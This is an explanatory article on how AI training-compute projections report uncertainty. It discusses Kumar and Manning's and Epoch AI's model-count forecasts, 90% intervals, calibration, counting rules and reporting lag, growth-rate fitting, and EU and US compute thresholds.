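# Reporting uncertainty in AI compute projections: 90% intervals, growth-rate assumptions and calibration

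## What a compute projection says and what its 90% interval claims

A compute projection forecasts how much computing power AI developers will use to train their models, or how many models will exceed a given level of training compute. Forecasters usually publish a middle value and a range around it, most often a 90% interval. Both the middle value and the range matter to governments, because some have included training compute thresholds in their AI rules.

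Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 of them, and ten thousand such chips would need a little under twelve days.

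An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude above 10^25. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The first model above 10^26 in the database behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The frontier is the training compute of the largest run to date. Training compute has grown by about 4x to 5x a year over the past decade. At that pace it grows by an order of magnitude roughly every year and a half, so many models will soon exceed any fixed threshold that only the largest exceed today.

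### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a rule applies. Regulators who set one use compute as a proxy for capability and risk. Epoch AI justifies this by the link between training compute and scores on AI benchmarks. Kumar and Manning, following Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, describe thresholds as an initial filter that can identify models that deserve a closer look, because compute correlates with capability and is easier to quantify than other inputs to AI development. The number of models above a threshold is therefore a count of large training runs and doesn't measure how many of those models are dangerous.

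The most important threshold at present is in the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 51, in the text at ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model then falls into the Act's "systemic risk" class, and its provider has extra duties. The same article lets the European Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the Act.

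The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Since enforcement began, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Whether the threshold will last is less clear. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to one, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold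 within months, as Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The summary of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the package of amendments that took effect that July, lists no change to the threshold.

In the United States the comparable figure was 10^26 FLOP. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, placed requirements on "controlled models" above that threshold. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November 2026, noting that it had never been enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, confirms that the export-control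 entry for AI model weights was removed too. Forecasts from early 2025 that count models above 10^26 FLOP "for the Diffusion Framework" still estimate how many models exceed that threshold, but no longer how many the rule covers.

A threshold can also move with the frontier, for instance by covering every model within one order of magnitude of the largest run so far. The number of models above a fixed threshold grows each year, but Kumar and Manning's median forecast for this moving threshold is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

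### The forecasters and one headline

Three organisations supply most of the projections discussed here. Kumar and Manning's forecast came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute where Kumar was then a visiting fellow. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains the most widely used public database of AI models and has projected training compute since 2022. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published Romeo Dean's forecast of the world's total stock of AI computing power. Kumar and Manning took one of their growth rates from Dean.

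Much of this work is for officials. A regulator that expects thirty models and gets three hundred will have hired too few people or put duties on far more developers than it meant to.

Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. In April 2025, when Kumar and Manning wrote, there were about 30. They forecast that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, up from two when they wrote.

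The range comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which ran a model of AI development 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. Each run produced one possible count. The median, 165, is the middle count when all 1,000 are sorted from smallest to largest. About 50 of the counts fall below the 5th percentile, 103, and about 50 fall above the 95th percentile, 306. The 90% interval runs from 103 to 306.

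One run in twenty went above 306, so the top of the interval is not a ceiling, and the three published numbers don't show how much higher those runs went. Within the interval, the simulated counts are concentrated toward the low end. As many runs fell between 103 and 165 as between 165 and 306, though the upper range is more than twice as wide.

### Why the scale is logarithmic

The interval is lopsided, which is normal for quantities that grow by multiplication. Its upper end, 306, is 141 above the median, while its lower end, 103, is only 62 below it. The ratios are much closer. The upper end is 1.85 times the median, and the median is 1.60 times the lower end.

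Forecasters therefore work with the logarithm of compute. If compute starts at $C_0$ and multiplies by $g$ every year, then after $t$ years

$$\log_{10} C_t = \log_{10} C_0 + t \log_{10} g,$$

which is a straight line. Growth of 4x a year becomes a steady climb of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Errors become easier to compare as well, because a forecast that is twice too high and one that is twice too low miss by the same distance. On an ordinary axis, a decade of such growth looks like a flat line with a spike at the end. Counts of models are more awkward, since zero has no logarithm and some of the forecast counts include zero. For 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, the interval is 0 to 8.

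A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. This shape arises when many independent factors multiply together, because their logarithms add. A lognormal quantity is never negative, it has a long upper tail, and its mean is larger than its median. Its 90% interval runs from the median divided by some factor to the median multiplied by the same factor.

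Choosing this shape can change an input's median even when its bounds stay the same. One input to Kumar and Manning's simulation is the largest-model share, the fraction of a year's total training compute that goes into that year's largest model. They considered values from 0.05 to 0.50. A uniform distribution, in which every value in that range is equally likely, has a median of 0.275. For 2025 to 2028 they used a lognormal centred halfway between the logarithms of the two bounds, which has a median of about 0.16, more than two fifths lower. They did this because they expected more developers to compete at the frontier, but a reader could not tell that from the bounds alone.

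### Three things called a "90% CI"

In their abstract, Kumar and Manning label the range of 103 to 306 a "90% CI". Elsewhere in the paper they call such ranges both confidence intervals and prediction intervals, apparently meaning the same thing. Statisticians distinguish the two, and strictly speaking the output of a simulation is neither.

A **confidence interval** is a range, estimated from data, for a fixed but unknown quantity such as the slope of a trend. The 90% describes the method used to compute the range. If a statistician repeatedly collected new data and computed the interval each time, about 90% of the intervals would contain the true slope.

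A **prediction interval** is a range for a future outcome, such as the training compute of a particular model next year. It must account for both uncertainty about the trend and the scatter of individual outcomes around it, so it is always wider than an interval for the trend alone.

An invented example gives an idea of the gap. A forecaster has one large model from each of nine consecutive years, fits a straight line to the logarithms of their compute, and finds growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, with the models typically 0.2 orders of magnitude off the line. For a later year $x$, the margins on either side are

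$$\text{trend: } q s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2}} \qquad \text{outcome: } q s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of models, $s$ the scatter, $x_i$ the years observed, $\bar x$ their average, and $q$ a multiplier that sets the level at 90% (about 1.9 here). For the tenth year, the trend margin comes to a factor of 1.9 in either direction and the outcome margin to a factor of 2.9. With a hundred models from each year instead of one, the trend margin would shrink to about 6%. The outcome margin would still be a factor of 2.1, because of the lone 1 under the root, which stands for the scatter of single models and which no amount of data removes. Someone who reports the confidence interval for a trend as though it were a range for the next model will look far more certain than the data allow.

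A **percentile range from a simulation** describes the simulation's output, and with enough runs it does so accurately, whatever happens in the world. It is also a valid 90% prediction interval if the model has the right structure and the right distributions for its inputs and for any scatter in the outcome itself, but if any of these is wrong, the interval can be valid only by luck.

A simple simulation shows how much the interval's accuracy depends on that condition. Suppose the growth rate is the only uncertain input, the model count always rises with it, and the forecaster draws it from a normal distribution. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the count then correspond to growth rates 1.645 standard deviations below and above the mean. If the true standard deviation of growth is twice what the forecaster assumed, outcomes will land inside the "90%" interval only 59% of the time. If the forecaster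 has the spread right but sets the mean one standard deviation too low, the figure is 74%. A mistake in the rule that converts growth into a count makes the interval similarly unreliable. Running the simulation a million times instead of a thousand fixes none of these errors, because the extra runs only estimate the percentiles of the wrong distribution more precisely.

### Calibration, and doubt about the model itself

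Readers want 90% intervals to be calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches the long-run frequency. If a well-calibrated forecaster issues many 90% intervals, about nine in ten will contain the outcome. The share that actually do is called coverage. Calibration and coverage describe a collection of forecasts, so one outcome can't show whether Kumar and Manning were well calibrated. If 320 models exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, their interval will have missed, but one 90% interval in ten should miss. A count of 200 would fall inside the interval, which wouldn't settle the question either. Calibration also isn't enough to make forecasts useful, because a forecaster could get 90% coverage by giving nine ranges as wide as zero to a billion and one impossible range.

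Intervals contain the true value less often than stated mostly because forecasters leave out some sources of uncertainty. A simulation can carry uncertainty about the values of a model's inputs through to the result. But the percentiles don't reflect uncertainty about whether the model has the right inputs, structure and data unless the forecaster finds a way to include it.

Forecasters partly choose which uncertainties an interval covers and which they treat as assumptions. Epoch AI projected model counts under three scenarios, "conservative", "median" and "aggressive", which differ in investment, in the number of models released each year and in how many of them come close to the frontier. Each scenario has its own 80% interval, which covers only the inputs that stay the same across scenarios, such as the price-performance of hardware and the length of training runs. Each interval is therefore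 conditional on investment and the number of models following that scenario's path, and Epoch AI doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

Kumar and Manning instead treat growth in total compute as a random input to their simulation. For the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, their median is 24 and their 90% interval is 12 to 38. Epoch AI's three scenarios give about 10, 30 and 80 for almost the same date. The two groups used the same database, and their central figures are close even though they counted models somewhat differently. But Epoch AI's aggressive scenario is more than double the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. An official who used 38 models as a cautious upper figure would be relying as much on Kumar and Manning's choice of input distributions as on any trend in the data.

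Kumar and Manning write that their intervals reflect uncertainty in the model's parameters but not in their data, which come from a database of notable models that misses many others. They suggest that considering the whole interval gives some insurance against this. It gives little protection, because missing models that belong in the count would make the whole range too low. In that case, the chance of more than 306 models is greater than the 5% the interval implies, and the chance of fewer than 103 is less than 5%.

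## Deciding what is counted and how the outcome will be measured

Anyone who checks at the start of 2029 whether Kumar and Manning's interval of 103 to 306 models contained the outcome will need a rule for which models to count and a source for how much compute each one used. Two people with different rules could reach very different totals from the same facts and disagree about whether the forecast succeeded. Forecasters avoid this by writing a resolution statement in advance that specifies the quantity, the date and the source that will decide the outcome.

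### Notable models and all models

Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's set of "notable" models, as did Epoch AI itself. In April 2025 a model qualified if it met any of five criteria, which Kumar and Manning list: more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance (usually on a recognised benchmark), or indisputable historical significance.

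These criteria leave out many models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had likely used more than 10^23 FLOP. It considered 156 of them notable and had specific compute estimates for only 84 of those. At that level, its projection used only these 84, about a quarter of the models it knew about.

The effect is much weaker close to the frontier. Kumar and Manning note that most models trained with around 10^25 FLOP in 2023 probably met at least one criterion, because the largest model that year used only five times as much compute. But 10^25 FLOP will not stay close to the frontier. Their median forecast has three models above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, which would put the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP more than three orders of magnitude below the largest run. That is about how far 10^23 FLOP was below Grok-3 in May 2025.

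Under the 2025 criteria, cost would have made up for much of this. A run of 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at late-2023 prices, according to *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), so it could easily fall short of $1 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025 and would qualify on cost alone.

Epoch AI has since changed the criteria. According to *Inclusion*, a page of Epoch AI's documentation describing the database as of June 2026, a model now needs either 5,000 citations or a training cost of at least $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, whichever of the two amounts is greater. Staff can also add models at their discretion. On similar hardware, 1% of the cost buys about 1% of the compute, so once the largest run passes 10^27 FLOP, a new model just above 10^25 will no longer qualify on cost alone. Kumar and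 Manning's median forecast is that two models will pass 10^27 by the end of 2026. A forecast of notable models made under the old criteria could turn out too high simply because Epoch AI now calls fewer models notable.

Such changes are easy to miss. Epoch AI's *Changelog* ends in July 2025 and has no entry for this one, and the database's main page still gave the figure of 1,000 citations in July 2026. The definition of "frontier model" also changed, from the top five models by compute at the time of release to the top ten.

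To correct for the missing models, Kumar and Manning tried giving smaller models a larger share of the compute. In their main simulation, models within one order of magnitude of the year's largest receive about 90% of all training compute. When they lowered that to roughly 75%, the median count above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 rose from 165 to 359, with a 90% interval of 205 to 637. They don't present this as the right size of correction, since nobody knows how many models are missing, but a correction that more than doubles the median is too large to leave to the reader's judgement.

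### One training run, several models

Developers often train one large model and then build several products from it by further training. Epoch AI's projection counts only new training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and the reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, count as one. Kumar and Manning also leave out adaptations. European guidelines for the AI Act, as Epoch AI summarises them, treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A regulator could therefore have more models to supervise than either forecast implies, even if the forecast is accurate under its own counting rule.

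The projection's rule is hard to apply when developers don't disclose what a model was built on. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes both GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that was probably built on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that base model was GPT-4o, the two should count as one under the rule.

A model's compute total also depends on whether further training is counted. Epoch AI's database lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuned with another 3 × 10^24 exceeds 10^25 FLOP only if the two amounts are added together.

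Kumar and Manning's forecast covers released models. Epoch AI also includes models that are publicly known but unreleased, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta had announced but was still training. Rahman and colleagues note that companies may train an unknown number of large models in secret. A forecast that includes internal models may be more relevant to safety, but outsiders can't check it.

A count of the models covered by a particular law would also differ. Kumar and Manning warn that the AI Act doesn't cover models available only outside the EU, and that it's unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose models. Three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list (Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3) are video generators.

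### Totals and dates

A count can cover every model so far or only the models of one year. Kumar and Manning give running totals for fixed thresholds such as 10^25 FLOP, but count only each year's new models for the threshold that moves with the frontier. Their figure of 165 models at the end of 2028 is therefore a running total, while their figure of 15 models within one order of magnitude of the frontier covers only models new in 2028.

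Dates cause a similar confusion, because Epoch AI's refer to the start of the year and Kumar and Manning's to the end. Epoch AI's median scenario has 80 models above 10^26 FLOP "by 2028", meaning the start of 2028. The comparable figure from Kumar and Manning is their median for the end of 2027, which is 47, with a 90% interval of 27 to 81. Epoch AI's 80 is just below the top of that interval. Kumar and Manning's median for 2028 is 81, which nearly matches Epoch AI's figure but is for a date a year later.

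### Reporting lag

Even with perfect definitions, a count taken on the last day of the year would be too low. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days of their release, but it can take months to add others. A model that is notable only for its citations may take years to collect enough.

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) counts the notable models in Epoch AI's database every year, and two editions of its AI Index give an idea of how late models are added. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which used a snapshot from March 2025, reported 105 models for 2023 and 61 for 2024, an apparent fall of 42%. *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which used a snapshot from February 2026, reported 119 and 98, a fall of 18%. In the eleven months between snapshots, the count for 2024 grew by 61%, and the count for 2023 was still growing more than a year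 after that year ended. The later edition's count for 2025, 95 models, will probably rise too.

Kumar and Manning fitted their model in April 2025 using 296 AI models from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because its data were especially short of small models, which would have distorted the spread of model sizes as well as the total. They used 2024 data only for the year's largest model, which they set to GPT-4o's estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, because Epoch AI records the largest models first.

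Lag also affects the trends that forecasters extrapolate. The yearly number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks most of this fall is due to missing data, because the fall began in an earlier year in a copy of the database from a year before. Its aggressive scenario is based on the assumption that the whole fall is due to lag, and it reaches 310 notable models in 2030. The median scenario is based on extrapolating the growth since 2010, and it reaches 162.

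### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

If a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it prefers to count the operations, a method set out in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. For most language models the count is approximately

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes in training, counting repeats. Each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training procedure works out how to improve it.

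If the number of parameters or the amount of data is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Training ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a top speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips achieved 30% of their top speed, as assumed, the training used 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50%, which is also within the typical range, it would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. The uncertainty is larger for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts at tasks. In a March 2026 analysis, Epoch AI assumed a fourfold range for this kind of training, with chips achieving between 5% and 20% of their top speed.

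Both methods need details that developers increasingly withhold. According to Stanford HAI, by early 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found that training compute was among the subjects companies were most opaque about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although new questions and newly added companies may explain part of the drop.

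The remaining option is to estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model with undisclosed compute, then takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold of 10^25, when the model had used 7.9 × 10^24.

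The errors are also likely to be overestimates. Developers learn to get better scores from the same compute, so a newer model judged against older ones will seem to have used more than it did. Epoch AI declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. Epoch also doesn't use it for reasoning models, because their scores depend on how much compute they use when answering as well.

The database gives each record a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval. The true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate for a "confident" record, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. If a model's estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the errors are lognormal, the chance that the model exceeded 10^25 FLOP is about 85% if the record is "confident", 69% if it's "likely" and 63% if it's "speculative".

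### The list of models above 10^25 FLOP

To find models above the EU threshold, Epoch AI reviewed the recent releases of seven developers with enough hardware for very large runs, among them Google, OpenAI and Meta. It searched benchmark leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for models that scored as well as those known to be near or above the threshold. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For video generators, which have no standard benchmarks, it compared their output quality with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

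The result was 33 models, plus 22 that Epoch AI believed to be below the threshold but could not rule out. Only nine of the 33 have estimates labelled "high-precision", and ten are "speculative". Six of the estimates lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small downward revision could remove any of them from the count. One of the six is Inflection-2.5, whose developer said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. That would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4, but Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperformed a predecessor that had used that much.

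Earlier counts also had uncertain cases. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had 81 confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP and 86 more that might exceed it. By that October, there were 127 confirmed models and 94 uncertain ones, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024).

The list of 33 models dates from mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives the count for June 2025 as "over 30", and in late November 2026 the detailed list still ended with models from that time. By then the wider database had grown to more than 3,700 models of all sizes, but none of the short analyses in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from mid-September to early December 2026 updates the list. Developers announced about two models above the threshold per month in 2024. Even at that pace, about 34 more would have followed by November 2026, so anyone comparing the forecasts with the actual count has to rebuild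 the list first.

### The outcome has an error range too

A recorded count is therefore an estimate with its own uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that the nine high-precision entries on the mid-2025 list are all correct, that each of the other 24 has an 85% chance of exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and that each of the 22 doubtful models has a 25% chance. The expected count is about 35, with a 90% interval of roughly 30 to 39 if the errors are independent. The real range is wider because many of the estimates rest on the same benchmark curves and the same guesses about hardware, so an error in those would move a whole group of models across the threshold together.

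Kumar and Manning's simulation has no step for this error. Suppose that in 2029 the recorded count is equally likely to be too high or too low, and is within a factor of 1.5 of the true count nine times in ten. If that error is independent of the forecast's own error, the two combine on the logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares. On each side of the median,

$$\log_{10} f_{\text{recorded}} = \sqrt{(\log_{10} f_{\text{forecast}})^2 + (\log_{10} 1.5)^2},$$

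where $f$ is the ratio between the median and the end of the interval. The interval of 103 to 306 for the true count becomes about 89 to 345 for the recorded count. If the database systematically misses models, the forecaster must also move the whole interval down, since widening it doesn't correct a bias.

### A resolution statement

The following statement would suit a new forecast of models above the EU threshold. It uses Epoch AI's full database, so changes to the notability criteria don't affect the result, and it allows six months for late entries.

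> We forecast the number of AI models that used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute and that their developers released on or before 31 December 2028. A developer has released a model once people outside the organisation can use it, by download, through an app or through a programming interface. A model still counts if the developer later withdraws it. We count models of every kind and from every country, whether or not Epoch AI calls them notable. Models that share an original training run count as one, and their compute is the total, including all fine-tuning, for the released version that used the most. Our source is the file of all models in Epoch AI's database on 1 July 2029. A model counts if its central compute estimate, with any fine-tuning added, exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Where the file has no estimate, two reviewers whom we name today will make one by Epoch AI's published methods.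 If Epoch AI has stopped updating the file, they will compile the list themselves under the same rules. The reviewers will publish this central count, a low count of models whose 90% range lies wholly above the threshold, and a high count of all models whose range extends above it. We will score our 90% interval against the central count, and we will say so if the low or high count would have changed the result. The interval includes our uncertainty about missing models and errors in the compute estimates.

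## Choosing a growth rate and a range around it

After deciding what to count, a forecaster needs a growth rate for compute. Kumar and Manning had two candidates. The total training compute of the models in their data grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast based on chip production and company shares gave 3.4x a year. Over four years, the higher rate yields almost twelve times as much compute as the lower one.

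### Fitting a line to past models

To estimate growth from past data, a forecaster plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fits a straight line:

$$\log_{10} C_i = a + b\,t_i + e_i$$

Here $C_i$ is the compute of model $i$, $t_i$ its release date in years, and $e_i$ its distance above or below the line. The usual method, least squares, picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the sum of the squared distances as small as possible. The slope $b$ is growth in orders of magnitude a year, so the growth rate is $g = 10^b$. Its 90% confidence interval depends on the scatter $s$ of the models and on how widely their dates spread around the average date $\bar t$:

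$$10^{\,b \pm q\,\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

As before, $q$ sets the level at 90%. The invented forecaster from earlier has one model from each of nine years. The estimated growth rate is 4.0x a year, and the standard error of 0.026 gives an interval of 3.6x to 4.5x.

Many analysts use a bootstrap instead of the formula. They draw a new sample of the same size from their list of models, at random and with repeats allowed, and refit the line. They do this a thousand times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the slopes as the ends of the 90% interval. Either way, the interval covers only how much the slope would vary if the models had scattered differently around the line, not doubt about which years to use, which models belong in the data, or whether growth was constant.

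### Period, data and the shape of the trend

In 2024, Epoch AI fitted many trends to training compute. For notable models from 2010 to May 2024, the estimated growth rate was 4.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For notable models since February 2022, the estimate was similar, at 4.4x, but the interval was 1.5x to 11.8x. Two years of widely scattered models leave the growth rate very uncertain, though a forecaster might still prefer the recent data in case growth has changed.

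A growth rate fitted over a long period can miss a recent change. In early 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter since 2022 and estimated growth of 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Epoch AI has since reported that this quantity grew by roughly 6x in 2023 and by only about 2.5x a year from 2024, which is below the earlier interval. That interval was reasonable for the average growth rate since 2022, but it would have been a poor range for growth in 2026.

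A few unusual data points can have just as large an effect. In that 2024 analysis, Epoch AI defined frontier models as those among the ten largest at release, and its results for them depended on two DeepMind systems that play the board game Go, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Training them took an enormous amount of compute for the time, mostly to simulate games that served as training data. Epoch AI tried three shapes of trend, with and without the two systems. For the shapes that allow the growth rate to change, the table gives the rate after the change, which occurs around 2018 in the best fits.

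| Shape of the trend | With the AlphaGo systems | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth since 2010 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) |
| One change in the growth rate | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| One change in the growth rate, with a jump in level | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |

The interval for constant growth doesn't overlap with the interval of 2.8x to 4.1x, although both come from the same models. The AlphaGo systems are far above the trend just before the change, so they pull up the end of the earlier line. If the later line has to start where the earlier one ends, it starts too high and climbs too slowly. Allowing a jump between the lines removes most of the problem, because the later line can then start lower.

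Epoch AI compared the shapes using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and constant growth scored clearly worse than the others. In the main text of its analysis, Epoch AI calls the 3.3x version the best fit when the two AlphaGo systems are included, but in the appendix the version with a jump, at 4.4x, scores better. Without those systems, the 4.2x and 4.8x versions have almost equal scores.

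Whether to include the AlphaGo systems depends on what the forecast is for. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred estimate because it considered them unrepresentative of modern machine learning, and Kumar and Manning also removed the AlphaGo family from their data. Excluding them seems right for a forecast mostly about language models, but it would be less safe if developers again began to use most of their training compute to generate data through simulation.

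Epoch AI found that training compute for language models alone grew by 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024, because these models started small and had to catch up with the rest of the field. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5x a year around mid-2020, roughly when GPT-3 came out. A forecaster who extended the 9.5x trend would have assumed that the catch-up growth would continue.

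Epoch AI summarized its findings as compute growth of 4x to 5x a year. The same analysis using only the data available before GPT-3 would have given 3.2x for notable models (2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x). Epoch AI's later estimate falls between those two intervals. However, the growth rate stayed about the same when Epoch AI varied the number of models counted as the frontier from one to twenty.

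### Building a rate from its parts

A fitted trend doesn't explain why compute grew. A forecaster who splits compute into factors can ask whether each one will keep growing.

Epoch AI found that, for frontier models since 2018, the number of chips grew by 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41x and the length of training runs by 1.53x. These multiply to 3.6x, but a line fitted directly to training compute gave 4.2x. The two differ because developers disclose different details about different models, which leaves gaps in the data. Among the models for which all three factors were known, the product grew by 4.3x. Even when no forecasting is involved, an annual growth multiple calculated from separate factors can therefore be off by 0.5 or more.

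The breakdown is still useful because training time may be close to its limit, and a forecaster looking only at the overall trend would have no reason to consider that. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth of 4.2x would fall to about 2.7x. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

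*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, multiplies yearly growth in chip efficiency by yearly growth in chip production. Dean expects chips to become 1.35x more efficient each year, which continues a historical trend and fits Nvidia's announced and rumoured products. Dean expects production to grow by 1.65x a year, limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that connects memory to processors. Capacity for both is expected to double each year, but Dean divides that growth by 1.2 because the chips are getting harder to make. The combined rate is about 2.25x a year, enough to raise the world's stock of AI computing power from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

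The last factor is the share of that stock used by the leading AI company, which Dean expects to grow by 1.5x a year. Multiplying 2.25x by 1.5x gives annual growth of 3.4x in the leading company's compute.

Kumar and Manning instead treat the 1.5x as growth in the share of the world's AI chips that goes to AI work, so they use 3.4x for AI workloads as a whole. (They also swap the labels on 1.35x and 1.65x, which doesn't affect the product.) Dean's figure for the world's total stock is 2.25x. If Kumar and Manning had used it with the same weights, their central growth rate would have been 3.3x instead of 4.1x.

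The mistake may matter less than it seems, because 3.4x a year is a reasonable rate for the developers who train most of the largest models, even though it is too high for AI computing as a whole. In Dean's forecast, the combined share of AI computing held by OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI efforts at Google and Meta rises from 21% at the end of 2024 to 65% at the end of 2027. Their share grows 1.46x a year while the total stock grows 2.25x a year, so their combined computing grows 3.3x a year.

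Kumar and Manning apply a growth rate of 3.4x through 2028, which is harder to defend for the final year. Dean's forecast ends in December 2027, and Dean warns that limits on silicon wafer production would then slow growth in chip production from 1.65x to around 1.25x. With the same efficiency gains, the world's stock of compute would grow by only 1.7x a year.

Dean gives no interval for the 3.4x. A forecaster could estimate one by putting a range on each of the three factors and combining them. Suppose each factor's 90% interval extends a factor of 1.2 above and below its central estimate. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 1.37, and the range is 2.5x to 4.7x. If the errors all go in the same direction, the factor is 1.73 and the range is 2.0x to 5.9x. The right range is probably somewhere in between, because strong demand for AI would both speed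 up chip production and help the leading companies buy a larger share.

### What is growing, and how fast, in 2026

It matters which quantity a growth rate describes, because the quantities are growing at quite different speeds. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

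| Quantity | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x |
| Computing power available to OpenAI | 2024 and 2025 | about 4x |
| World stock of AI computing power | 2025 | about 3x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5x |
| Chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.5x |

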